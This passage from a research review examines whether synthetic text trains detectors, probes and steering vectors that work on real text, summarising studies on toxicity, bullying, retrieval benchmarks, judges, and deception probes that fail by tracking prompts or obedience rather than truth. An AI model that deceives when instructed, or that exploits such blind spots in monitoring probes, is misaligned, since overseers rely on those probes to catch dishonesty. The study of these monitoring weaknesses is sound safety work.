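This explanation is plausible, but the number of different insults does not correlate well with performance among the synthetic sets. The larger Llama 3 model used the fewest on the ParaDetox sentences (293), and its data produced a better detoxifier than the smaller Llama's data, which had 342 different insults. Qwen3 32B used 386 on the film reviews, almost as many as people did, and the resulting detoxifier scored 0.338. Heavy repetition of one word might still do damage, but Pletenev and colleagues did not even out the word frequencies to test this.

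The results also depend on which half of each pair is synthetic. Pletenev and colleagues cite earlier work in which models wrote neutral versions of real toxic sentences, and detoxifiers trained on these pairs performed about as well as those trained on human pairs. A detoxifier reads toxic text and writes neutral text, so synthetic toxic text affects what it learns to recognise in its input. Classifiers and probes only read text, so the less successful arrangement, in which the toxic half is synthetic, is the relevant one for them.

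### Cyberbullying conversations written from scratch

*Synthetic vs. Gold* (Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3, a GPT-4 model and Grok 2 to invent group chats about bullying, rather than rewrite existing ones, and to label each message as harmful or harmless. The human data was 2,192 WhatsApp messages from student role-plays, labelled by linguists. The role-plays and the invented chats started from the same situations, such as a boy inviting his class to his ballet show.

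On 439 human messages, a classifier trained on human data reached 80.9% accuracy. The best results from synthetic data were 75.5% with Llama, 69.8% with GPT and 52.7% with Grok. Always answering "harmless" would score 69.7%, about the same as the GPT-trained classifier, because 69.7% of the test messages are harmless. The difference is clearer in macro-F1, which was about 0.77 for human data, 0.66 for Llama's and 0.43 for GPT's, compared with 0.41 for always answering "harmless".

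Part of the failure probably comes from differences in the proportion of harmful messages, which was 6.6% for GPT, 65.3% for Grok and about 30% for the human messages. Using requested levels as labels avoids this problem.

Kazemi and colleagues also mixed human and synthetic messages, and their results support a less optimistic reading than theirs. Half of the human messages alone gave 80.4% accuracy, while a half-human, half-synthetic mixture gave 79.8%, so the synthetic half added nothing. They point out that the mixture came close to the full human set, but the human half did too. Adding synthetic messages to all the human ones raised accuracy to 82.2% at best, while repeating the human messages until the set doubled in size gave 81.6%. The synthetic data did help when human data was scarce. With a tenth of the human messages, accuracy was 69.6%, and adding Llama's conversations raised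 it to 75.6%.

### Training on a benchmark's own recipe

A retriever trained on rewrites can also get a high score because its test consists of similar rewrites. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on MathNet-Retrieve, a benchmark in which a retriever must find a reworded version of a competition maths problem among 117,088 documents. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the correct documents and also near-misses, which are small edits of the query that change the problem. The benchmark has three tiers, which differ in how heavily Gemini disguised the correct document. The score is the percentage of queries for which the retriever ranks the correct document first.

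Habibullah and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B, on two sets of 6,145 rows from the same pool of source problems. Each row contains a problem, an equivalent version and usually some near-misses.

- For the *verified* set, a computer algebra program renamed variables, rearranged equations or reversed inequalities, and checked that the result was equivalent. It made near-misses by changing a constant, exponent, operator or inequality sign, and confirmed with a counterexample that the problem had changed. The prose stayed the same.
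- For the *recipe* set, Qwen3 32B wrote the equivalent versions and the near-misses using the benchmark's published prompt, almost word for word. A language model judge discarded failures.

They also trained a *reference* model on rewrites from an unrelated prompt and the verified near-misses. The table gives averages over eight training runs, alongside results for the original model without this training.

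| Test | Original model | Verified | Reference | Recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tier | 8.3 | 17.1 | 46.9 | 62.4 |
| Medium tier | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Hard tier | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Real duplicates in different languages | 84.7 | 56.5 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| Real duplicates in the same language | 62.4 | 51.3 | 39.2 | 46.3 |

On the easy tier, the recipe model beat the verified one by 45.33 points. Several simple explanations can be ruled out. The recipe set had 1.7 times as many near-misses per row, but a model trained on a verified set with the same number scored no better. About a third of the rows in both sets started from problems that also appear as benchmark queries, but this overlap accounts for only 1.24 points of the gap. The recipe model can't have learned only patterns specific to Gemini, because a different company's model wrote its training data.

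Replacing the algebraic edits with rewrites from the unrelated prompt recovered 29.85 of the 45.33 points, and rewrites from a second unrelated prompt recovered 22.15. About half to two-thirds of the gap therefore came from using language model rewrites of any kind.

Habibullah and colleagues attribute the other 15 to 25 points, depending on the comparison, to the benchmark's own prompt. But the exact wording can't be essential, because their close paraphrase of the prompt and their version asking for the same thing in a clearly different style both gave easy-tier scores five to six points higher than the original. Keeping a benchmark's prompt secret would therefore give little protection, since a researcher could accidentally get the same advantage with a similar request.

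### The back-translation control

A language model's rewrites have a language model's style and reword the whole problem, whereas the algebraic edits leave the prose unchanged. Learning to match reworded problems is a real skill, and arguably the one the benchmark should measure. The 30 points would be a legitimate gain if that skill explained them.

To separate the two, Habibullah and colleagues machine-translated the problems into another language and back, which rewords the prose without a general-purpose language model. They combined these versions with the verified near-misses, as in the reference set, and recovered only 1.76 points, so some rewording is not enough to produce the gain.

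The control covers only as much rewording as back-translation produces. A translation system has to follow its input fairly closely, but a language model can reorganise a problem, merge its sentences or describe the same objects differently. Perhaps the retriever needs to be trained on rewording that thorough, whoever does it. Habibullah and colleagues acknowledge this limit but still attribute the gain to authorship rather than to the depth of rewording, which the control can't establish. Finding out how much of the gain is an artefact would require people to rewrite the problems as freely as the language model does.

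### Duplicates that no language model wrote

Some olympiad problems appear in the booklets of several countries, so they provide real duplicates. Habibullah and colleagues used 393 problems with a duplicate in another language and 125 with a reworded duplicate in the same language.

Across languages, the recipe model's lead over the verified model shrank from 45.33 points to 9.74, and both did worse than the original model. Within one language, the recipe model was 5 points behind, with a 95% interval from 13.4 behind to 3.4 ahead. All the training text was in English, so the models may have partly forgotten how to match languages, which complicates the cross-language test. The same-language test avoids this problem but is too small to detect modest differences.

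With a larger version of the model, the order reversed. Training on the recipe set gave a score of 77.8 on the easy tier, compared with 39.5 for the verified set. On cross-language duplicates, the recipe set gave 71.0 and the verified set 83.7. These scores come from one training run per set.

The score is inflated only when the correct document has to rank first. When Habibullah and colleagues counted a correct document anywhere in the top five, the recipe model led the verified model by 7.33 points on the easy tier and 7.48 on the cross-language duplicates.

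Training on rewrites from the unrelated prompt, without near-misses, raised the score on cross-language duplicates from the original model's 84.7 to 93.8. Training on back-translated text without near-misses raised it to 94.6. Adding verified near-misses to the rewrites lowered the score by about 16 points, to 78.0, while near-misses from language models lowered it by 8 to 10 points.

But those same near-misses raised scores on the hard tier from almost zero. On that tier, the query looks very different from the correct document and nearly identical to the wrong ones. Training pairs with the same arrangement could teach a retriever to rank close copies low, which would hurt it on real duplicates. This is my guess, but it would fit the scores. The versions of a document in a graded corpus also differ from the source by regular amounts, and a model that sees them together could likewise learn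 that pattern.

Training on data made with a benchmark's own procedure doesn't always have this drawback. Habibullah and colleagues reconstructed the procedure behind MELD, a set of 270 pairs of mathematical statements, each restated in the language of a different subfield. Training on data made this way raised the MELD score by 27 points. It also raised the score on cross-language duplicates, to 90.7, so the model seems to have learned mostly the task.

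### Judges that mark synthetic and real answers

A judge's accuracy on synthetic text can be misleading too. In Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), *RealMath-Eval*, four language models marked 224 answers by high school students to 14 exam problems, and 224 answers that other language models had written in the role of a student. Human experts marked both sets by the same procedure. The judges had no special training on either kind of answer, so the study compares test data rather than training data.

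All four judges were more accurate on the synthetic answers than on the real ones. Gemini 3 Pro was wrong by two points or more on 12.8% of synthetic answers and 28.7% of real ones, compared with 26.9% and 41.1% for GPT-5.2, 17.4% and 26.3% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and 43.4% and 48.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Vague marking rules don't explain the errors on real answers. When a second person marked 50 of them, the two human marks were identical in 82% of cases and never differed by two points, whereas no judge matched the human mark exactly in more than 38% of cases.

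Students write less tidily than language models, but this difference in style seems to explain few of the judge's large errors. Mao and colleagues took 72 real answers that a judge had marked wrongly by at least two points, and had them rewritten in a standard format with the reasoning intact. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 88.9% of them. Even this small improvement may overstate the effect of style, because a judge that marks its worst cases again will usually get a few right by luck.

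The content of the mistakes seems to matter more. The synthetic errors were more alike than the students' errors, and they were easier for a separate language model to predict. If the same is true of flattery, a judge could reliably sort a rewriter's stock compliments into five levels and still misjudge the more unusual ways people flatter each other. Researchers would miss this problem if they checked the judge only on their own corpus.

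### Detectors of machine-written text

*TSM-Bench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) found that traces of a model's style can mislead even a detector of machine-written text, which is meant to detect that style. The paper compares two kinds of machine-written Wikipedia text. *Generic* text comes from a bare request to write an article about a subject. *Task-specific* text comes from jobs that editors give to language models, such as summarising an article or writing a paragraph from supplied material.

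Four existing detectors were 92% to 98% accurate on generic text, but only 47% to 73% accurate on task-specific text. Quaremba and colleagues then used English text from GPT-4o to train one detector on generic text and another on task-specific text, which consisted of summaries and introductory paragraphs. The detector trained on generic text was 100% accurate on generic text but 50.2% accurate on task-specific text, no better than chance. The detector trained on task-specific text was 90.7% accurate on that kind of text, 92.8% on generic text, 88.8% on news and 87.5% on reviews.

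An analysis of the words and symbols behind the predictions suggests why. The detector trained on generic text relied heavily on formatting, such as the "==" and "#" that mark section headings. Generic articles contained enough of these marks for the detector to work without learning subtler differences. Task-specific text is closer to human writing, so a detector trained on it must use other differences, many of which also appear in generic text.

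However, training a detector on a constrained task doesn't guarantee that it will work on other tasks. A detector trained only on paragraphs that GPT-4o continued was 92.0% accurate on that task and about 50% accurate on the other three. The difference between generic and task-specific training was much smaller in Vietnamese than in English.

In one task, the models rewrote biased text to make it neutral. Trained detectors averaged 64.0% on single English sentences and 79.7% on paragraphs, compared with 90.9% on summaries. Lightly rewriting a short text therefore seems to leave a weaker trace than composing a new one. This is encouraging for graded corpora, although a trace that is hard to detect in one sentence may be obvious over a whole reply.

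### What the successful cases have in common

The rewritten abusive posts transferred best to real text, and they required the least from the rewriter. People had written the abuse and chosen the labels, and the same prompts were used on abusive and harmless posts, so most of the rewriter's habits should have affected both classes equally. When language models had to invent the toxicity or bullying themselves, classifiers trained on their output did worse than those trained on human data. A graded corpus keeps the advantage of real source documents, but the rewriter has to add the behaviour, and more of it at each level. Casula and colleagues' results are therefore a better guide to how well rewriting preserves a behaviour than to how well it creates one.

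However, models trained on invented text can still work on real text. SyCL's passages were all synthetic but still made good training data for real searches, and the MELD model also did better on real duplicates. In both cases, the training labels seem to have depended mainly on whether one text answered the other or stated the same thing, which was the relation each task was about. In the weaker cases, the model could learn something easier, such as an often-repeated insult, a heading mark or the contrast between a free rewrite and a near-copy.

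These experiments differ in task, model and source material, so the pattern is suggestive at best. A cleaner test would start with one set of real posts and have the same model make two corpora, one by rewording abusive posts and the other by adding abuse to harmless ones. Training one classifier on each corpus, with equal numbers of texts, and testing both on the same untouched posts would show how much accuracy drops when the model has to add the abuse itself.

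## What do activation probes trained on synthetic text respond to?

Unlike a text classifier, an activation probe can use information that isn't in the text being classified. A model's activations at one token reflect everything the model has read so far, including instructions that never appear in the reply, and can also reflect how predictable the text is to the model. A probe trained on synthetic data can therefore learn to respond to things that a person reading the corpus wouldn't see.

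Bohacek and colleagues trained probes on graded rewrites but tested them only on replies made the same way. The best evidence on transfer comes from two-class data, with either high-stakes and low-stakes messages or honest and deceptive answers.

### High-stakes and low-stakes messages

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted a low-compute way to flag conversations in which a chatbot's answer could lead to serious harm. When they asked GPT-4o directly for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, the results relied too heavily on particular words, so they split the task in two.

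GPT-4o first wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Both situations in a pair had the same topic, type of user and factor deciding the stakes, such as permanent harm. GPT-4o was also told to make them similar in length. In one pair, a teacher and her students discover that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, while another teacher's students lose interest in their compost bin.

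GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone might send in each situation, and was told to make the two as similar as the situations allowed. The two messages shared a tone (casual, polite, angry or vulnerable), language (English, French, German or Hindi), format and approximate length (20 to 200 words). Like the random instructions in SyCL, these settings add variety to the corpus without predicting the label.

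Next, GPT-4o rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10 and its confidence in that rating. McKenzie and colleagues discarded messages rated 4 to 7, those with a confidence below 8, and those with the most telltale words. This left about 8,000 messages.

Discarding the middle makes the labels more reliable but may also strengthen cue words, as other filtering by a judge may. A classifier that only counted words got 88.9% of the training messages right, though the paper doesn't state whether this was before or after removing the telltale messages. Its most useful words included "safety", "crisis" and "emergency" for high stakes, and "minor", "simple" and "whiskers" for low stakes.

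### Testing the probe on other text

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside datasets. These included medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and prompts people wrote to provoke harmful answers. One of the six, a set of conversations about using software tools, was synthetic.

To measure how different these datasets were from the training text, the researchers compared word frequencies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

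KL = Σ P(w) log( P(w) / Q(w) )

P(w) is the frequency of token w in the test set, and Q(w) is its frequency in the training text. The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical. It was 0.02 for held-out synthetic messages and between 0.82 and 2.50 for the outside datasets. The synthetic messages averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the outside datasets ranged from 23 to 804.

The best probes had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages and about 0.916 on average across the outside datasets. This means the share of pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes texts that they ranked wrongly rose from under 1% to about 8%, a fairly small loss for such a large change in the text. A classifier based on word counts did much worse on the outside data, so the probes had learned more than a list of words. But at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best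 probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones.

The test was also easier than real use would be, because GPT-4o labelled the outside datasets as well and McKenzie and colleagues again discarded everything it rated from 4 to 7. An AUROC of 0.916 on clear cases does not show whether a probe can tell a 5 from a 7, which someone building a graded corpus would want to know.

Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, a probe could also score well by learning how GPT-4o in particular labels high stakes. The researchers checked this by labelling a sample themselves. Their labels matched GPT-4o's on 86.7% of items and one another's on 77.6%, so GPT-4o's labels are at least close to their own.

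### How one word can change the result

The cue words still affected the scores. A message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors counted as high-stakes until the researchers deleted "emergency". Phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a message that really was high-stakes. Both "emergency" and "minor" were among the words that best predicted the label in the training data.

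The design of the probe helps to explain how a single word can do this. McKenzie and colleagues mostly used an attention probe, which has two learned lists of numbers, q and v. For a message with activations a₁, a₂ and so on, its score is

score = Σ wₜ (v · aₜ), where wₜ = exp(q · aₜ) / Σ exp(q · aᵤ)

The product v · aₜ measures how high-stakes token t looks, and wₜ is that token's weight. The weights add up to 1.

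One word can outweigh the rest of a harmless message if the probe gives it enough weight. Suppose a message has ten tokens, and "emergency" gets a value of 4 while each of the others gets −1. With equal weights, the score is (4 − 9)/10 = −0.5, which the function σ turns into a probability of 0.38. If "emergency" gets half the total weight and the other tokens share the rest, the score is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and the probability rises to 0.82.

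Other errors were related to the kind of text. On the mental health posts, the probes often raised false alarms on very short remarks such as "What's the schedule?" The shortest training messages were meant to be about 20 words long, so the probes had seen little or nothing like this. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the outside datasets improved the probes. Even with 256 such examples, probes trained on both these and the synthetic messages did better than probes trained on the outside examples alone.

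### Deceptive answers in eight styles

Researchers who study deception usually produce examples by telling a model to lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) examined what probes learn from such data. Four Gemma 3 models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that asked for honest answers and once with one that asked for false answers. For each model, Kumar trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the answers.

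Kumar then added a style to both prompts, such as that of a pirate, a five-year-old or a robot. Honest and deceptive answers had the same style, so a probe could not use style to predict the label. The table gives the AUROC of the original probes, which were trained only on neutral prompts.

| Model | New questions, neutral prompts | Average over eight styles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.999 | 0.652 |
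| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.999 | 0.609 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.485 |

All four probes were almost perfect on neutral prompts, but the one for the largest model was no better than guessing once a style instruction was added. Kumar's explanation is that the probes learned small differences in style that the neutral prompts produced between honest and deceptive answers. Larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, so they are more likely to overwrite those differences.

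Another of Kumar's results fits this explanation poorly. A classifier that used only the words of the answers was close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.56 for the smallest model and 0.48 for the largest, so any difference in style must have been one that word counts largely miss. The probes could also have been responding to something outside the answers, such as the instruction to lie.

### Adding styles to the training data

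In a second experiment, Kumar added answers in four of the styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the training data for the 4B and 27B models. The new probes had average AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983 on the other four styles. Kumar concludes that the earlier collapse came from narrow training data, because adding a few styles was enough for the probes to work on unfamiliar ones.

However, for the 27B model, the second experiment changed the layer as well as the training data, using activations from layer 34 instead of layer 27. It also included probes trained only on neutral answers, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. All the figures below are averages over the same four styles, which none of the probes had seen in training.

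| Model | First experiment, neutral data | Second experiment, neutral data | Second experiment, four styles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

Even without new styles in the training data, the 27B model's AUROC rose by 0.436 between the experiments. Adding the styles raised it by another 0.062, so most of the recovery seems to come from the change of layer. The styled answers may have helped indirectly, since Kumar chose the new layer during the second round of training. The 4B scores on neutral data also rose between the experiments, and the paper doesn't explain why.

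The added styles still helped, particularly for sarcasm, where the 27B probe improved from 0.793 to 0.932. But the choice of layer may matter more to anyone training a probe. On neutral prompts, every layer past the first 30% of the network had an AUROC above 0.996, so scores on a held-out set from the same corpus would barely differ between a layer that worked on new styles and one that failed completely.

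### The instruction to deceive

The models often failed to lie when told to. Depending on the model, between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive contained the correct answer. Kumar kept these responses in the data, still labelled deceptive, much as a graded corpus labels a document with the requested level even when the rewriter misses it.

A probe that detected false answers should have had trouble with these examples. In the 4B data, about 59% of the deceptive answers were false. Suppose a probe ranked all of these above the honest answers, but couldn't distinguish the remaining 41% from honest answers. Its AUROC would be

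0.59 × 1 + 0.41 × 0.5 ≈ 0.80

The probe had an AUROC of 0.998. When Kumar tested successful and failed lies separately, the AUROCs were 0.998 and 0.999. For the 27B model, they were 1.000 and 0.998. The probes detected that the model was under a deceptive prompt, whether or not it went on to deceive.

The check for successful lies only searched the text for the reference answer, so it counted one answer as a lie for giving "World War II" when the reference was "WWII". Mistakes like this put some answers in the wrong group, but they would have to be very common to explain almost identical scores.

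Kumar suggests that such a probe might still be useful for detecting an intention to deceive. But the results would be the same if the probe responded only to the effects of the prompt, which Kumar considers more likely. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examples of deception produced without a system prompt requesting it.

Graded rewriting avoids the most direct form of this problem if one model rewrites the documents and another processes them to produce the probe's activations. The second model never receives the request for level 4 flattery, so the request can affect its activations only through the text. If the researcher instead collects activations from the rewriter as it writes, the request is in its context, and a probe could predict the requested level even when the reply doesn't flatter at all.

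### Moving from one kind of deception to another

Kumar also tested each probe on other kinds of deception, including role-plays in which a character had to deceive someone and answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs. With the 27B model, the probe trained on factual questions had an AUROC of 0.460 on the role-plays and 0.147 on the contradicted beliefs. The second figure is well below chance, so the probe usually ranked deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. The role-play probe scored 0.774 on factual questions but only 0.222 on contradicted beliefs.

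The choice of layer mattered a lot for style, so it could have caused these failures too. Kumar retrained the probes at the layer that worked best for each target set, found no improvement, and concluded that the model represents the different kinds of deception differently. The evidence for this is hard to assess because the paper gives the 27B model's average transfer score before retraining as 0.602, but the six individual scores it reports average 0.418.

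Reversed rankings could also come from a shortcut, such as length, that goes with deception in one dataset and with honesty in another.

### Truth, likelihood and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for specific shortcuts of this kind. They compared eight probes from earlier research, which differed mainly in their training data, on answers from models playing people with false beliefs. One system prompt, for example, made the model a staunch conspiracy theorist, and the user asked whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. The researchers counted an answer as false if it contradicted what the same model would say as an ordinary assistant. Their dataset has 15 such personas and 8,916 answers from three models.

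In the first test of the probes, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so true answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and false ones followed a persona prompt. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the prompt. The second test removed this clue by putting both true and false answers after the persona prompt.

They also built three sets of questions in which the true answer had a property that normally goes with falsehood:

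- In the *likelihood* set, earlier rounds of a game rewarded wrong answers, so the model considered the wrong answer more probable.
- In the *belief* set, the model played someone who privately held a false belief but didn't have to express it. The true answer contradicted that belief.
- In the *compliance* set, the true answer broke a formatting rule. If the model had to answer 7 + 6 in square brackets, the choice was between "(13)" and "[11]".

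The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers as the positive class.

| Training data | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements without a chat format | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
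| True statements after instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-plays in which a character has a reason to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's replies when asked "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements as chat replies, plus forced wrong answers (the new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

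Most of the earlier probes look respectable in the first column, but all of those in the table fall below chance in the last one. They usually ranked "[11]" as more truthful than "(13)", so they were responding to obedience more than to truth. (The only earlier probe that scored above chance on compliance, which the table omits, ranked answers backwards on other tests.)

In some cases, the training data offers an obvious reason. When a prompt asks the model to state a fact, a false statement also disobeys the prompt, so the examples labelled dishonest were also the disobedient ones. A true statement likewise disobeys an instruction to be untruthful. But the overlap between dishonesty and disobedience doesn't explain every result. The probe trained on "Did you lie?" also failed the compliance test on Llama, even though the model in its training data lied because it had been told to.

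Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe on data in which a third of the examples put truth and obedience in conflict. For example, the system prompt might require the answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is labelled honest even though it disobeys the system prompt, and "No" is labelled dishonest. The model also assigns the obedient answer a far higher probability, so these examples separate truth from likelihood as well.

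A probe trained with these examples should do well on tests of the same shortcuts, as the researchers acknowledge. Its performance on the personas is more informative because those answers are full sentences on subjects such as astrology and phrenology, while the training data was simple statements about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols.

Most of the gain in the ordinary test came from the choice of token, while the change in training data removed the shortcut. Moving the simplest probe from the last token of the statement to a marker at the end of the turn raised its AUROC on personas with their own prompts from 0.628 to 0.900, but on compliance only from 0.070 to 0.164. Training on the forced wrong answers then raised the persona score to 0.981 and the compliance score to 1.000, even without the chemical symbols.

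### The same data with another model

The training method can also affect what a probe learns. One probe not in the table used nearly the same data as the one with instructions to be honest or untruthful, but was trained with logistic regression rather than by finding the main direction in which the activations differed. Its AUROC was 0.438 when both answers followed the persona prompt, compared with 0.824 for the other probe.

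What a probe responds to also depends on the model that supplies the activations. When von Klinski and colleagues repeated the compliance test, the probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt scored 0.032 on Llama, 0.989 on Gemma 3 27B and 0.355 on Gemma 4 31B. The same kind of training data produced a probe that did not respond to obedience in one model but depended on it in another. A corpus that produces a good probe for one model may therefore need testing again for the next.

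On Gemma 4, the probe trained on "Did you lie?" passed all three tests with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in each, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues take this as a sign that they haven't found all the shortcuts.

Kumar had tested a related idea, that deception probes detect uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions. The correlation between uncertainty and the probe's score never exceeded 0.454 in absolute value, and removing uncertainty from the activations lowered AUROC by at most 0.004. This rules out one simple shortcut for Kumar's probes, but it doesn't contradict the likelihood results, because a model can be certain about the next token after reading either a probable or an improbable answer.

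### Text that the model did not write

Text is *on-policy* for a model if that model wrote it in response to the given prompt, and *off-policy* otherwise. A graded rewrite corpus is usually off-policy for the model whose activations the probe reads, because another model wrote most of it. Even if the probed model did the rewriting, the text is still off-policy, because the model was responding to a rewriting prompt rather than the user's original question.

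Putting a true answer after a conspiracy theorist's prompt also makes it off-policy, which might have been enough to make the probes fail. To check, von Klinski and colleagues put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, which made the false answer off-policy instead. The average AUROC across all the probes was 0.798, compared with 0.676 after the persona prompt and 0.778 when each answer followed its own prompt. Off-policy text therefore doesn't explain the failures by itself. Which answer the shortcuts favour seems to matter more, because after an assistant prompt the true answer is usually more probable and also follows the prompt more closely.

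That comparison changed only the test text. The new probe is better evidence about training, because the researchers supplied all of its training statements and answers instead of letting the model write them. It still had an AUROC of 0.980 on answers Llama wrote itself, and 0.945 and 0.964 on answers from the two Gemma models. So off-policy training data can work, although these experiments didn't compare it with on-policy data on the same subjects.

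Likelihood may be a harder problem for graded corpora. The level 0 bakery reply is close to what a chatbot would normally write, while "What a magnificent letter!" is probably less likely. Likelihood may therefore fall with each level of flattery, even if every version has the same length and punctuation. A probe could learn to detect improbable replies, and would then give a high flattery score to an unusually rude one.

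## What does a steering vector built from such text contain?

A steering vector made from the model's activations on this corpus changes what the model writes, so the corpus's artefacts can end up in its replies. If the flattering versions are longer, steering towards flattery may make replies longer too. If a probe made from the same activations responds to length or likelihood, its scores are wrong, but the model's output doesn't change.

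The standard vector v is the difference of means between texts with and without the behaviour. Suppose the model represents the behaviour along a direction u_b and the style along a direction u_s, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Anything with the same average in both groups cancels out, which leaves

v = Δb · u_b + Δs · u_s

Here Δb and Δs are the differences between the groups' averages. In the two-feature classifier example, they were 2 for behaviour and 4 for style, so v = 2u_b + 4u_s. The length of v is √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.47, and its cosine with the behaviour direction is 2/4.47 ≈ 0.45. (A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles.)

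Changing the steering strength doesn't change this mixture. Adding half of v moves the activations by 1 in behaviour and 2 in style, and adding twice v moves them by 4 and 8.

The difference of means is safer than a classifier in one respect. Suppose wordiness and flattery rise together within each level, but average wordiness is the same at every level. The difference of means depends only on the averages, so it ignores wordiness, whereas the best classifier corrects for it with a negative weight. Using the classifier's weights as a steering vector would therefore push replies towards flattery and away from wordiness, although the more flattering levels were no less wordy on average.

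In a real model, the directions for different traits need not be at right angles. If the model represents flattery and enthusiasm in similar directions, part of v lies along both, and how much of that part is an artefact depends on the definition of flattery.

### Using the middle levels

With five levels, a researcher can use all of them instead of subtracting one end from the other. Let μ₀ to μ₄ be the mean activations at each level. Fitting a straight line to them by least squares gives the average change per level:

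d = (−2μ₀ − μ₁ + μ₃ + 2μ₄) / 10

The middle levels also allow a check on the vector v = μ₄ − μ₀. The position of level k between the two ends is

p = (μₖ − μ₀) · v / ‖v‖²

This is 0 for level 0 and 1 for level 4. In the invented examples below, the behaviour rises evenly from 0 to 2, and only the style differs. The last three columns give the cosine between the behaviour direction and the vector from each method.

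| Style at levels 0 to 4 | Positions of levels 1, 2 and 3 | Difference of ends | Line through all levels | Line through levels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The middle levels fall between the extremes in every row, so that result alone is weak evidence of a clean vector. Their spacing is more informative, since the second row shows the large jump to level 1 that appears when level 0 is an untouched source. Regression on all five levels reduces this artefact only slightly, while leaving out level 0 removes it. If a style rises evenly with the behaviour, the spacing doesn't reveal it and regression doesn't remove it.

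A jump can also come from the behaviour itself, if the rewriter added most of the flattery in one step. Using readers' ratings in the regression instead of the requested levels would account for this.

In Bohacek and colleagues' data, the average reply length differs by 84 tokens between +3 and neutral, but by only 19 between the two extremes, +3 and −3. A steering vector built from the extremes should therefore contain less of the length artefact than one built from +3 and neutral.

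In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) fitted directions to graded scores, though not to rewrites. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain every answer. The answers determined each character's scores on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and the explanations became the character's description. The model then answered ten questions in keeping with each description while the researchers recorded its activations.

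They averaged the activations of all characters with the same score on a trait, then fitted a weighted sum of these averages to predict the score. This regression runs in the opposite direction from the one above, so it can give weight to features that merely help with prediction. Averaging first should reduce that problem, because it evens out other differences between characters.

Frising and Balcells compared these directions with those from singular value decomposition, which finds the directions of greatest variation without using the scores. At the last token of the prompt, the two sets of directions were almost at right angles, so most of the variation between characters had little to do with the trait. In a rewrite corpus, a method that finds the greatest variation could similarly pick out topic or style rather than the behaviour.

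The regression directions also separated adjectives that the researchers hadn't used for fitting, distinguishing those associated with high levels of each trait from those associated with low levels. But the comparison didn't include a difference of means, so it can't show whether graded scores work better than two classes.

### Steering to a requested level

A direction fitted to graded levels of a trait doesn't necessarily give gradual control over it. Frising and Balcells had a steered model choose the five of ten statements that suited it best. They could shift its choices from introverted statements to extraverted ones, but the choices changed in jumps, at unevenly spaced steering strengths. Steering had little effect on open-ended text.

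Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026), in *FATE-5*, tested whether several methods could give a model a requested personality, with each trait set between 0 and 100. For steering, they used an earlier method to build one vector per trait, scaled each vector by the requested level, and had the model answer questionnaires. The correlation between requested and measured levels ranged from 0.15 to 0.78, depending on the model and the wording of the questions. The typical error (root mean square) was 26.8 to 28.8 points, compared with 28.9 for always giving the midpoint.

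Some of these errors may come from poor scaling. If requested levels are spread evenly from 0 to 100, a correlation of 0.78 would leave an error of about 18 points after a linear correction to the scale. However, Cho and colleagues measured the correlations while changing one trait at a time, but measured the errors with all five traits set at random, so interference between the vectors could also explain the difference.

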